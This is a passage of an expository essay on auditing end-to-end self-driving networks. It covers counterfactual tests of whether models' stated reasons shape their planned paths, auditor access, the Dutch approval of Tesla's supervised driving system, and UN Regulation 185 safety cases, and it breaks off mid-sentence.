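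The most direct test is to change the stated reason and see whether the planned path changes too. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same and edited the text before the model planned its path. In one edit, "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became "nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". In other tests, they deleted the text or reworded it without changing its meaning.

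They subtracted the effect of rewording, since any new text can shift the path a little. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The second and third columns, calculated from their results, give each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. The last column shows how often an unedited path ended on the side the model had stated.

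| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1 (earlier version) | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | about 0% | too few cases |

AutoVLA's path usually matched the decision in its text, but the path depended more on whether there was any text than on which decision the text contained. This is probably because the same images and driving instructions shape both the text and the path. The model's stated reasons can therefore describe the path accurately without having much influence on it.

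Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and driving weak, which is fair for ORION but less clear for Alpamayo 1.5. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo's path by about 2 metres more than rewording did, which is over half the width of a typical lane. A car also shouldn't follow a false reason too readily. If someone edits the text to remove a pedestrian who is plainly in the crosswalk, a good driving model should still stop. A small effect therefore suggests that the stated reasons explain the driving poorly, but it may also make the car safer.

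The researchers also edited the images. They removed an object that the model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and had the model write a new reason and plan a new path. The new reasons never treated the missing object as still there, so the text depended on the scene. But the planned path didn't always change with the reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while its path stayed about the same.

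### Three views of Alpamayo

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasons with contradictory ones and found no change in its path, but they tried this on only one scene. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) report a broader study in a driving simulator, VLADriveBench, in which Alpamayo 1.5's reasons shaped its actions but ORION's didn't. Together with the results from Manalu and colleagues, this makes it likely that Alpamayo's reasons have some influence on its driving, though they are far from a full account of it.

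Yu and colleagues collected 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs from simulated scenes and judged the stated reason in each without looking at the path. They called a reason reliable if it matched the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third failed, mostly because they didn't match the scene. One stated reason was to keep a distance from a vehicle ahead in the car's lane, but that vehicle was in the next lane. The reasons were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of keeping to the lane, but in only 16 of 42 cases of changing lanes.

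Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 didn't match the path, so the model gave both a reliable reason and a matching path in only 74 of the 150 cases. These rates don't apply to ordinary driving because Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety.

The match was much better here than in Manalu and colleagues' left-or-right comparison, where fewer than half of Alpamayo 1.5's paths ended on the stated side. Curved roads may explain part of the difference. Yu and colleagues warn that following a curve can look like changing lanes unless the tester measures the path against the lane. Manalu and colleagues judged the side from where the path ended and describe no correction for curved roads, so a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend could count as having gone right.

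Mismatches between a car's path and its stated reason are useful even if the reasons aren't faithful. In the set collected by Yu and colleagues, 7 of the 26 paths that didn't match a reliable reason were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. The team built an automatic monitor that compares them and flags most of the unsafe mismatches, but it also raises many false alarms and can't catch an unsafe path that matches its stated reason.

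An auditor could also ask the model questions. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models with 7,285 questions about which parts of a scene affect the car's driving. At a junction, for example, a green light matters now and a pedestrian at the kerb could matter soon, while a car parked off to the side is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5, which is trained to drive, scored 36.9%, though the researchers counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong. A general-purpose model built on the same language model scored 34 points higher, so training a model to drive can make it worse at explaining what matters.

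Across the 13 models, the correlation between answering correctly and predicting the recorded path was close to zero. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but good answers can't replace testing the driving. Good paths in recorded scenes aren't enough either. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest average path error, 0.68 metres, but this rose to 2.90 metres when the question changed the scene, for example by turning a light red. The researchers had to construct the correct paths for those changed scenes because nobody had driven them.

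### How much access an audit needs

Most of these methods require access that makers rarely give. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors of AI systems in general should have it. With black-box access, an auditor can only supply inputs and observe outputs. This makes it hard to study components separately, understand how a system will behave in new cases, or find the cause of a failure.

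Full access to the network lets an auditor read and change its internal activity, retrain it, and calculate which small changes to the input would most affect the output. For a car, that calculation could help a tester find an arrangement of cones that fools the software without trying thousands at random. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see information about how developers built the system, including its training data. An auditor could then check how many closed lanes the training data contains before deciding what to test.

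Makers can object that full access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need to take away a copy of the network. They could work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, like the aviation representatives Koopman describes, or send their experiments to the company's computers and receive only the results. This answers most of the objection, although a company would still have to trust the people it lets in.

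Cost is a harder problem. Fitting a probe requires scenes with known answers, and retraining can rearrange a network's internal numbers, so the auditor may have to fit new probes for every release. It would be cheaper for the maker to do the routine work while the auditor chose some of the scenes and kept them secret, but the auditor would then depend more on the maker's tools.

The most serious objection is that the methods are immature. Experiments on Alpamayo 1.5 have given conflicting results on whether its stated reasons affect its path at all, and a simple probe can miss a fact that the network contains. A regulator who refused approval because of one low probe score could easily keep a good car off the road, but approving a car because its explanation was convincing would be a more dangerous mistake.

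This is a good reason not to treat the results of these methods as conclusive, but it does little to justify refusing auditors full access, because full access also lets them run every behavioural test that black-box access allows, and choose better ones. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had and which methods they used, so that readers can judge the result.

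### No pass mark for a whole model

Even with full access, an auditor has no threshold score above which a world model as a whole is good enough. A high average score can hide a dangerous error. Suppose the positions of pedestrians across a road have a standard deviation of 5 metres. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.98 then has an average squared error of 0.5 m². It could be about 0.7 metres off in every scene, or exact in 99 scenes out of 100 and about 7 metres off in the last, which could be the scene with a worker behind a digger.

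Setting a pass mark for interventions is just as hard, because more influence isn't always better. A car should rely heavily on an officer's order and hardly at all on the colour of a worker's shirt, and how much it should rely on each can change from scene to scene.

A pass mark for one narrow claim is more realistic. A maker might claim that after its car loses sight of an officer who ordered it to stop, the car remembers the order for ten seconds. A tester could choose 300 scenes and require three things in each: a probe finds the order, the car waits, and the car sets off too early when the tester erases the order from the network's activity. If all 300 scenes pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the claim fails in fewer than 1% of similar scenes.

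To approve the whole model this way, a regulator would need a list of every fact that matters in the operating domain and a score for each. It would also have to decide whether a strong score on hidden pedestrians could make up for a weak one on lane closures.

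## The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, which the company has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The system is built around a single learned network, and RDW approved it although nobody has a pass mark for such a network's world model. The system steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles junctions, in cities and on motorways, and drivers may take their hands off the wheel.

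The approved software is still a driver-assistance system, so a human driver must supervise it and stays responsible. Tesla therefore had to show only that the software is safe with an attentive person watching it, which is much easier than showing that it can drive safely alone.

### A driver in place of a verified model

When RDW announced the approval, it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", citing its strict monitoring of the driver. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver keeps looking away, the car warns them and eventually locks the system for a while.

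Finland's transport agency, Traficom, is even more explicit. Its specialist Jukka Juhola calls the driver's monitoring and intervention "the system's primary means of risk management" (Traficom, 2026).

A simple formula shows what this does to the evidence:

$$\text{crash rate} = e \times m.$$

Here $e$ is how often the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and $m$ is the chance that the driver fails to correct it in time. Suppose the software makes one such mistake every 1,000 km and its drivers miss one in 1,000, which gives one crash per million kilometres. A better network might make a mistake only every 10,000 km, but if its drivers relax and miss one in 100, the crash rate is the same. A regulator who has only the crash rate can't tell which network is in the car.

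### An exemption for a network that doesn't fit the rules

In the European Union, a new type of car or driving system needs type approval before sale, which means an authority has decided that it meets the rules. For driver-assistance systems, those rules are in UN Regulation 171. Two RDW officials, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), explain in *ADAS L2 developments* why an end-to-end network may not meet all of them. The regulation sets specific limits, and engineers sometimes can't keep a learned network within them in real traffic. Traditional tests also rely on a car doing the same thing each time, which is less certain with such a network.

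Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation offers a way round this for new technology. The maker must explain why the technology conflicts with the rules, and must supply test results proving that it is at least as safe as the requirements it wants to escape. In Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for its application, the company asks for five exemptions. They would allow the system to:

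1. start manoeuvres itself on highways without asking the driver to hold the wheel
2. do the same on all other roads
3. start a manoeuvre even if it has just detected that the driver isn't paying attention
4. corner harder than the regulation permits
5. exceed the speed limit it has detected, in certain cases, to suit the surrounding traffic.

The third request is odd for a system whose safety depends on the driver's attention. Tesla argues that inattention before lane changes is rare. In North America, 2.5% of 513 million lane changes followed an attention warning in the previous seven seconds, which is still nearly 13 million lane changes.

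None of the five exemptions concerns what the network represents. Tesla does claim that learning from human drivers gives the network "good understanding and control" of tasks such as anticipating danger and avoiding collisions. This is a claim about the network's world model, but the supporting studies measure driving.

An Article 39 approval applies at first only in the country that grants it. Other EU states may recognise it, and a committee of all member states votes on whether to extend it to the whole Union. The vote passes if at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, are in favour.

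### RDW's own tests

RDW described its work in June, after Dutch members of parliament had questioned the minister about it. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the assessment took more than 18 months and included:

- more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, with RDW's own equipment, in busy cities and in extreme weather
- more than 1,000 test runs
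- data from 1.8 million km that test vehicles had driven in Europe with the system
- a comparison of those vehicles with recent Teslas that didn't have the system
- a check of how Tesla had collected its data, and a separate review of its statistics by RDW's data experts.

This was a serious examination, and more demanding than what Tesla faces in the United States, where makers certify their own cars. But the 1.8 million km can't have come mainly from RDW's testing. One car driving for 3,000 hours at an average of 50 km/h covers 150,000 km. Most of the distance must have come from Tesla's test fleet, and RDW checked that those records were complete and accurate. Such a check can catch missing data or a faulty calculation, but it can't make up for situations that the test cars never encountered.

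The 1,000 test runs are RDW's own, but they provide little evidence about each kind of situation if the situations vary as much as RDW reports. If the runs covered 50 kinds of situation with 20 runs each, passing all 20 in one kind would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 14% there. RDW hasn't published how it divided the runs or how many the car failed.

In its public statements, RDW doesn't mention examining the network itself, such as by using probes, changing its internal activity or reviewing its training data. Gouweleeuw and Mostert describe an approval process for such systems that also includes an audit of the maker's organisation, a review of the safety concept and an assessment of the maker's simulation tools. RDW may have learned a good deal about the network's design that way, and it says it can't release commercially sensitive information. Still, it could have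 reached all its published conclusions without looking inside the network.

In April, RDW had described the system as "safer than" other driver-assistance systems. In June, it also changed this to "at least as safe as". The newer wording is closer to the legal standard, which requires only equivalent safety. Both times, RDW gave driver monitoring as the reason for its claim.

### Hard braking, horns and other stand-ins

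Tesla's evidence comes from far more driving than RDW's. In 2025, customers in North America drove almost two billion miles with the system on, and Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than when people drove its newer cars themselves. However, RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable.

In Europe, Tesla had only its engineering fleet, which drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that the company attributes to the system. Serious crashes are so rare that this distance can establish little about them. Tesla therefore also counts events that happen more often and that should be related to crashes. These stand-in measures, which researchers call surrogate safety measures, are:

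- activations of automatic emergency braking
- braking or speeding up at 3 m/s² or more
- cornering at 3 m/s² or more
- use of the horn
- use of the indicators.

Emergency braking is the most convincing of these because it comes on only when the car calculates that a collision is imminent. Tesla compares its engineering fleet with European customers who drove similar cars manually.

| Type of road in Europe | Miles with the system | Activations | Rate per million miles | Rate for human drivers |
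|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 530,000 | 4 | 8 | 113 |
| Main roads | 150,000 | 1 | 7 | 304 |
| Busier urban streets | 230,000 | 27 | 119 | 454 |
| Local streets | 54,000 | 37 | 683 | 654 |

The first three rows strongly favour the system, even allowing for the small counts, but the last row, for local streets, does not. Tesla acknowledges this and points out that 37 events are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 26% below the human rate to 44% above it. Tesla's summary, though, states that the European rates were 77% to 97% lower, which leaves out local streets and doesn't quite match the table for busier urban streets either. The local-street row bears most directly on the world model, because local streets are where a driver most needs to expect a child behind a parked van.

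The other measures are further removed from the car's internal model of the world. Horn use fell by at least two thirds, but only the driver can sound the horn. Tesla trains its European test drivers to touch the controls as little as possible, so low horn use in their cars is evidence of that training. An automated system that always indicates before it turns will do well on indicator use whether or not it has detected a cyclist beside it.

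Hard-braking data can make a worse car look safer. If a car detects a child late and brakes hard, the event counts against it, but if it never detects the child, it won't brake, and nothing is recorded if the child gets out of the way. Emergency-braking data has the same weakness because emergency braking also depends on the car detecting the obstacle.

A supervising driver can also hide the software's mistakes. If the driver brakes a second before the emergency system would have, the mistake isn't counted. Tesla's test drivers leave the system alone for longer than a nervous customer would, which may partly explain why the rate on local streets was 12 times as high for the European test fleet as for North American customers using the system. When people drove themselves, the European rate was only about twice as high. This can't be the whole explanation, since the European rate on highways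 was lower.

Tesla also acknowledges that its comparisons separate the types of road but don't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, such as in construction zones. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, so they may use it mostly where driving is easy. For example, if a tenth of the miles on local streets are difficult and have 1,000 emergency activations per million miles, while the rest have 100, people who drive all of them would average 190. A system that drivers use only on the easy miles would average 100, or 47% less, even if it drove no better than they do. The effect of drivers' choices would have to be much larger than in this example to explain all of the 84% reduction Tesla reports for local streets in North America, but nobody can work out from the published data how much of the reduction it explains. Tesla writes that readers should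 treat the results "not as causal estimates".

To get round this problem, Tesla also drove fixed routes in six European cities, where the driver doesn't choose the conditions. It counted more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights, roundabouts and crosswalks, and reports that the system passed over 99% of them with no safety-critical events. The system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabouts, so it failed about 77 times, or once in 91. Someone who drives through four roundabouts a day would see a failure about every three weeks, which may be acceptable with a driver watching. The routes also pass the same junctions repeatedly, and as the taxi networks showed, good performance on familiar trips is weak evidence of good performance on unfamiliar ones.

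### Whether drivers can catch the mistakes

If the driver is the main safeguard, a regulator has to verify the driver's part as carefully as it would otherwise verify the network's. Traficom spent months on this question. It viewed the system positively overall and noted that the software often makes safer decisions than a person would, but it had doubts about what happens when the software suddenly gets something wrong.

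A driver whose hands are off the wheel can't resist a bad turn immediately, because they must first grasp a wheel that may already be moving. If that takes an extra half-second at 100 km/h, the car travels another 14 metres. Tesla warns in its manual that the car may make sudden, unexpected manoeuvres, and Traficom concludes that drivers must anticipate where the system will go wrong. To do that, they need a fairly good idea of what the network can't handle, which regulators have found hard to establish. The agency added that a system based on deep learning may perform poorly in situations it wasn't trained for.

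Traficom also worried about overtaking on Finnish highways, where bends and hills hide oncoming traffic. The software will overtake on roads with sharp curves, even though, according to the manual, the system doesn't work at its best there. The concern relates to the second part of the working definition, because the car has to allow for a vehicle it can't yet see.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). ETSC asked for public evidence that the system improves safety beyond what mandatory features such as emergency braking provide, and asked how RDW had assessed overreliance over weeks and months of use. In June, ETSC (2026) wrote to transport ministers, arguing that drivers pay less attention as a system appears more capable. In the formula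 above, this means $m$ rises as $e$ falls. ETSC pointed to two fatal crashes in the United States that the NTSB had in March linked to overreliance.

RDW answered some of this in its June explanation. It gave the size of the test programme and said it now requires safety reports from Tesla monthly instead of yearly. But it published no data on how quickly drivers react with their hands off the wheel or how their attention changes over time.

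By then, according to RDW, nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands without any "relevant incidents". RDW didn't define a relevant incident or make clear whether the system was on for the whole distance. That distance, about 15 million miles, is far too short to compare death rates. It averages only 600 km per car, so most drivers had hardly had time to grow complacent. In late November, TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026) reported that RDW had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April. Taken literally, this is a weaker statement, because it allows for incidents that RDW judged not to need action.

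### Cameras that can't see

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's American software reliably detects when its cameras have a degraded view, for example because of glare, and warns the driver. The agency had escalated the investigation before the Dutch approval. According to ETSC, the concern is that the system may fail to detect the problem, or may detect it but fail to warn the driver properly.

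A system that doesn't notice when a camera's view is degraded has a gap in its world model, because the fourth part of the working definition requires it to register its own uncertainty. A system that notices but warns too late may have an adequate model and a badly set alarm. NHTSA could tell these faults apart if the car records its estimate of how clear each camera's view is, along with the time of the warning.

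The driver isn't a reliable backup here. A driver will notice fog, but low sun may blind one camera while the driver, shielded by a visor, sees clearly and has no reason to suspect a problem.

In its analysis of crashes in low visibility, NHTSA has also asked Tesla to explain several marketing claims, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, about texting while using the system, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. If marketing persuades drivers that they can look at their phones, a late warning becomes much more dangerous.

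The investigation is not a finding against Tesla, and the European software is different. ETSC asked RDW whether it had known about the case and what measures the European version contains. RDW says it tested in extreme weather, but it didn't mention the American investigation in its June explanation.

An auditor could test this part of the model fairly directly. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a one-second delay needs about 83 metres to stop. On a track, the auditor could gradually dim or dazzle the cameras and measure how far away the car still detects a stationary vehicle. The car should slow down or warn the driver before the detection distance falls below 83 metres. The auditor doesn't need access to the network if the maker supplies a record of what the car detected.

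### Road tests and the speeding margin

Some checks in other countries found problems. According to ETSC (2026), the Danish motoring association FDM found a serious error in the system's behaviour, but Denmark's road authority still recognised the Dutch approval. Belgium also recognised it in June. Road-safety bodies there later reported problems in 30 km/h zones (Playtech, *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită*, 2026), and the headline of Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) summarises the results of a road test from the autumn.

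Attempts to pass cyclists illegally don't prove that the car misjudged where the cyclists were. It may have tracked them accurately but not learned the Belgian rule. The speeding was even harder to interpret, because the approved system let drivers set a margin of up to 50% above the detected limit. A car doing 40 km/h in a 30 zone might have misread the sign, or read it correctly and used the margin.

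That margin became the main political obstacle. Sweden's transport administration wrote, in a letter that Reuters obtained, that the EU shouldn't approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed the speed limit, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. Tesla argued that the car sometimes gets the limit wrong and would drive too slowly without the margin, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt faster traffic. With the first argument, Tesla in effect admits that the car's world model sometimes contains the wrong speed limit, which the driver is supposed to correct.

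On 3 November, RDW approved a reduction of the margin to 10%, as Germany had demanded. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the margin now also returns to zero each time the car starts, and that other speed-related functions are off by default. In a 30 km/h zone, the highest setting falls from 45 to 33 km/h. The change improves safety, though not the network's model of the world. It also makes road tests more informative, because a car with the default settings that now does 40 in a 30 zone most likely has the wrong limit.

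### A new model under the same approval

RDW called the November changes minor and kept the approval in force. It could check a cap on the speed margin with a modest number of drives, because the cap should work the same way everywhere.

On 16 November, RDW announced that it had approved the next update, which warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires them to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制* reports that the update also includes general improvements to the underlying driving model. RDW tested the update on its track and on public roads and found no adverse effects.

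A new driving model, unlike a speed cap, raises the same problem as Waymo's updates, because RDW's 18 months of evidence came from earlier software. The approved version was 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web (2026), and Tesla's European data already mixed two generations of the network. How much of that evidence still applies depends on how much Tesla changed, which outsiders can't tell. Musk has announced a version whose network has ten times as many numerical settings. If Tesla brings it to Europe, RDW will have to decide whether to treat it as an update or as a new system.

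RDW at least gets to test each update before European customers receive it. American regulators don't have that power.

Other countries meanwhile began to recognise the Dutch approval. Finland did so on 10 November, as EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports, and Italy followed. Notebookcheck's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) counted twelve states by 2 December. Germany hadn't recognised the approval but promised to support EU-wide approval. France, which had been running its own road tests since September, said it wouldn't authorise the system as it stood.

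The committee of member states had not voted by early December. It discussed the system in June and October, and its agenda for 15 December lists a "possible vote". According to Notebookcheck, the European Commission wrote in a letter that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary first. If the committee rejects the system, the national approvals will lapse after six months. If it agrees, the Commission will have to adapt the general rules, which Traficom expects to take about two years. The technology will then be open to every manufacturer. The vote could therefore settle what European regulators require of supervised end-to-end networks in general.

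### What RDW has certified

The approval certifies RDW's judgement that a monitored driver using this system is at least as safe as one using a system that meets the ordinary rules. RDW had good reason to assess the driver and the system together, because that is how they operate on the road. Its tests also support a modest conclusion about the network, which must respond to traffic lights, cyclists and much else in roughly the right way to get through busy European cities in all weathers.

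But the published evidence doesn't test any of the four parts of a reasonable model separately. It includes no test of whether the car remembers a pedestrian who has walked behind a van, and no measure of how often the car is unsure when it should be. The approval didn't require such evidence, since the driver is there to make up for whatever the model lacks.

For the same reason, the approval is not evidence that the system is ready to drive alone. Without a driver to correct it, $m$ becomes 1, and every mistake counted in $e$ ends in a crash. The two networks in the earlier example each had one crash per million kilometres under supervision, but unsupervised, one would crash every 1,000 km and the other every 10,000 km.

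## The 2026 United Nations rules: safety cases, audits and simulation

A self-driving car has no driver to make up for what its world model lacks, so its approval has to rest on other evidence. The UN forum that writes vehicle standards has set the first international rules on that evidence. It adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that indexes the forum's documents. Both apply to automated driving systems in cars, buses and lorries, but not to driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's.

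### Who is bound, and from when

The two texts share most of their technical content but differ in legal force. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty used by the EU, Japan, South Korea and others. A maker gets approval from one member's authority before sale, and the other members recognise it. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, China and Canada, and it is not binding by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), members should start a process to bring all or part of it into national law, or tell the forum in writing why they can't.

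Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a legal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will apply from the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or opt out. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

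In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards if it finds a defect. No federal standard yet covers how an automated driving system must drive. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency has started work on performance requirements. It also describes a stronger power over vehicles that need an exemption from existing standards, such as those without a steering wheel. NHTSA can attach operating terms to the exemption and change them as the software develops. Driverless cars with ordinary controls generally need no exemption, so this power doesn't apply to them.

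Type approval therefore lets an outside authority examine the system before the public encounters it, but only the authority that grants the approval gets that chance. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft would extend to authorities that receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants it. A weak examination in one country could thus put a car on the roads of many others.

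### What an assessor receives

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and reports from cars in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. An assessor's work has four main parts.

1. *The audit.* The maker must have a safety management system, meaning a set of company procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, training staff and controlling changes. It must cover the whole life of the driving system, and an auditor checks it.
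2. *The safety case.* The maker submits its claims about safety, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence, and the authority reviews them.
3. *The tests.* The maker tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. The assessor then carries out confirmatory tests, which check whether the safety case holds up.
4. *The reports.* Each car must store safety-relevant data, and the maker must monitor its fleet and report significant events after approval.

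The confirmatory tests give the assessor the most freedom. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of draft guidance, the assessor may choose scenes after reading the system description, the safety concept and the maker's claims. The scenes can be inside the operating domain, at its edge or beyond it. An assessor who reads that a car recognises closures by their cones could remove the arrow board, or move the closure to a road just outside the approved area and check that the car does not drive there.

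Another part of the draft guidance bears more directly on the world model. If the car has a collision during the maker's road testing or the confirmatory tests, the maker must analyse the root cause. If the driving system contributed, the maker must give evidence before approval that it has dealt with the causes. In a crash like the one in Tempe, a root cause would be that the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, not merely that the car braked too late.

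Other provisions don't address the car's internal model of the world. The car must have some strategy for responding to police and other people who direct traffic, and the draft guidance gives "not overtake" as an example of an instruction. The strategy may be remote intervention or letting the officer drive the car. These options are sensible because they get the car out of the way, but a maker could meet the requirement with a car whose network has no internal representation of a rolling roadblock.

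The text of Regulation 185 also has gaps. In September, Britain pointed out that some requirements have no specific provision for assessing them and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It asked whether the assessment section should be aligned, simplified or removed. A guidance document that should get authorities to interpret the rules the same way is up for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect.

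The reports from cars in service could be more useful than the initial tests because they cover far more driving. European Commission researchers have tested measures that might warn of trouble before anyone is hurt. They checked how well each measure separated crashes from normal driving, using recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

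A car that fails to detect a vehicle could still score well on such measures, as with Tesla's braking data. An assessor would therefore need some of the figures from an independent source, such as a roadside camera.

### The competent and careful driver

The system must perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher standard than the average driver. The Scottish Law Commission, working jointly with the commission for England and Wales, compared it with two other standards, matching a human driver who doesn't cause an at-fault accident and being safer than the average driver. Some of the people it consulted thought all three were too low.

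Nobody keeps crash statistics for competent and careful drivers as a group. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves makers to explain how they determine and apply the competent and careful driver standard. They may compare the car with a reference driver, check it against a description of how a competent and careful driver behaves, or combine the two. The guidance does not rank these approaches.

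A maker could start from crash data and leave out careless drivers. Waymo's cars had 18% as many injury crashes as its human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. If careful drivers crash half as often as that benchmark, the reduction shrinks to 64%. Waymo's cars would fall short only if careful drivers crashed at less than 18% of the benchmark rate. So on injury crashes, Waymo has a good chance of meeting the standard on the streets it serves, whichever reasonable rate an authority picks for careful drivers.

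Single scenes depend much more on the choice. Suppose a worker steps out 15 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h, and the reference driver brakes at 7 m/s². The impact speed $v$ after a reaction time $t$ follows from

$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2a\,(d - v_0 t),$$

where $v_0$ is the starting speed, $a$ the braking and $d$ the distance. If the result is negative, the driver stops in time.

| Reference driver | Starting speed | Reaction time | Result |
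|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 40 km/h | 0.5 s | Stops just short |
| Slower | 40 km/h | 1 s | Hits the worker at 30 km/h |
| Slower but cautious | 25 km/h | 1 s | Stops with over 4 metres to spare |

A car that hits the worker at 25 km/h does better than the driver in the second row and much worse than the other two. Only the last row concerns the world model, because its driver slowed down before anyone was visible. If a maker gives the reference driver the same starting speed as its car, the comparison no longer accounts for this anticipation. Waymo appears to have done this after the Santa Monica collision.

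The freedom to choose is defensible, since a fixed formula for a careful driver in Stockholm may be wrong in Mumbai, and makers would tune their cars to it. But it means an assessor has to check the maker's model of the human driver as well as its model of the car. The starting speed would be a good first thing to check.

### Learned networks under a neutral rule

The drafting group's mandate requires its proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral, so a hand-coded driving system and an end-to-end network face the same duties. The accounts of the rules by Inside Global Tech and GlobalAutoRegs describe access to documents, records and test results, but mention no right for an assessor to obtain a network's parameters or to read or alter its internal activity.

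The drafters know the rules leave questions open. In October 2026, Japan proposed a way to deal with end-to-end systems in the next phase of the work. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how such a system makes decisions, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. Japan suggests identifying the issues, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, before amending the text. The group has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, also calls the rules a beginning and warns against treating them as a final validation of the technology.

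Japan's last concern complicates the duty to explain test collisions. If an end-to-end car clips a barrier during a confirmatory test, the maker can retrain the network on similar barriers and show that the new version passes. That is evidence of a repair, but it doesn't identify the cause, because different faults can cause the same wrong turn, as in the taxi networks. A strict authority could reject the explanation and ask for experiments on the network's internal activity, while a lenient one could accept the new test results. Judging by the published guidance, the rules would allow either, and I expect authorities to differ until the workshops on implementation settle the question.

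The Netherlands has proposed another approach, an "AI management system" that would regulate how a company manages data, model development, testing and changes. Its stated advantages include avoiding AI tests for each product and new approvals for each model update. That would suit companies that retrain their networks often, but a retrained network could then reach the road without any outsider having tested it. RDW's own checks on Tesla's updates currently prevent this.

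Access gets even harder when a carmaker buys its driving software. Britain has raised the idea of approving the software as a separate unit, so that authorities needn't repeat the assessment for every vehicle that uses it. Its paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. If the supplier doesn't explain a network, the carmaker can't explain it to an assessor.

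### A safety case for a closed lane

Suppose a maker wants approval for city driving and claims that its car enters a closed lane at no more than 1 in 2,000 closures (an invented figure). The maker's argument, which follows the usual structure, is that the car recognises nearly all closures, stays out of those it recognises, and asks for help with most of the rest. The maker adds that if a car enters a closed lane anyway, it will learn of this and repair the fault.

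| Claim | Evidence | Unverified belief about the model |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises 99% of closures | 5,000 recorded closures | It responds to the cones, and not to something that usually comes with them |
| It stays out of closures it recognises | 20,000 simulated approaches | Simulated cones affect it as real ones do |
| It asks for help in 95% of unclear cases | Logs of its questions | It is unsure whenever it is wrong |
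| The maker finds any remaining entries | Reports from the fleet | It can tell afterwards that the lane was closed |

An auditor could confirm every entry in the middle column and still not know whether the last column is true.

The third row does the most damage to the arithmetic. The maker reaches its figure by multiplying:

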